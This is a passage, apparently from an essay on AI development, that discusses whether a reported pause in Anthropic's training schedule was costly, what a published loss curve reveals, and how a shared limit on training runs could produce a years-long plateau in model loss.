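Outsiders can't easily tell whether the delay hurt Anthropic, either. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining some new models and would have spent those weeks on post-training anyway. The loss curve that Kaplan published four days later is consistent with this, because it includes an internal model from November with a lower loss than anything Anthropic had released. But the curve is equally consistent with Anthropic having another run ready to start and holding it back. Evaluators inside Anthropic could check the original schedule and what the chips were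 used for instead.

A longer pause, or a shared limit of the kind Pachocki proposes, could produce a flat stretch that lasted for years, much like the one from 2023 to 2025. The approach to it might look different, because gains usually shrink as a metric nears a ceiling, whereas a company that obeys a limit can improve at full speed until it gets there. Several companies would end up just above the same published number. Small experimental models, which cost little to train, would keep getting better for their size, so researchers could still forecast a lower loss for a large run that nobody was allowed to start.
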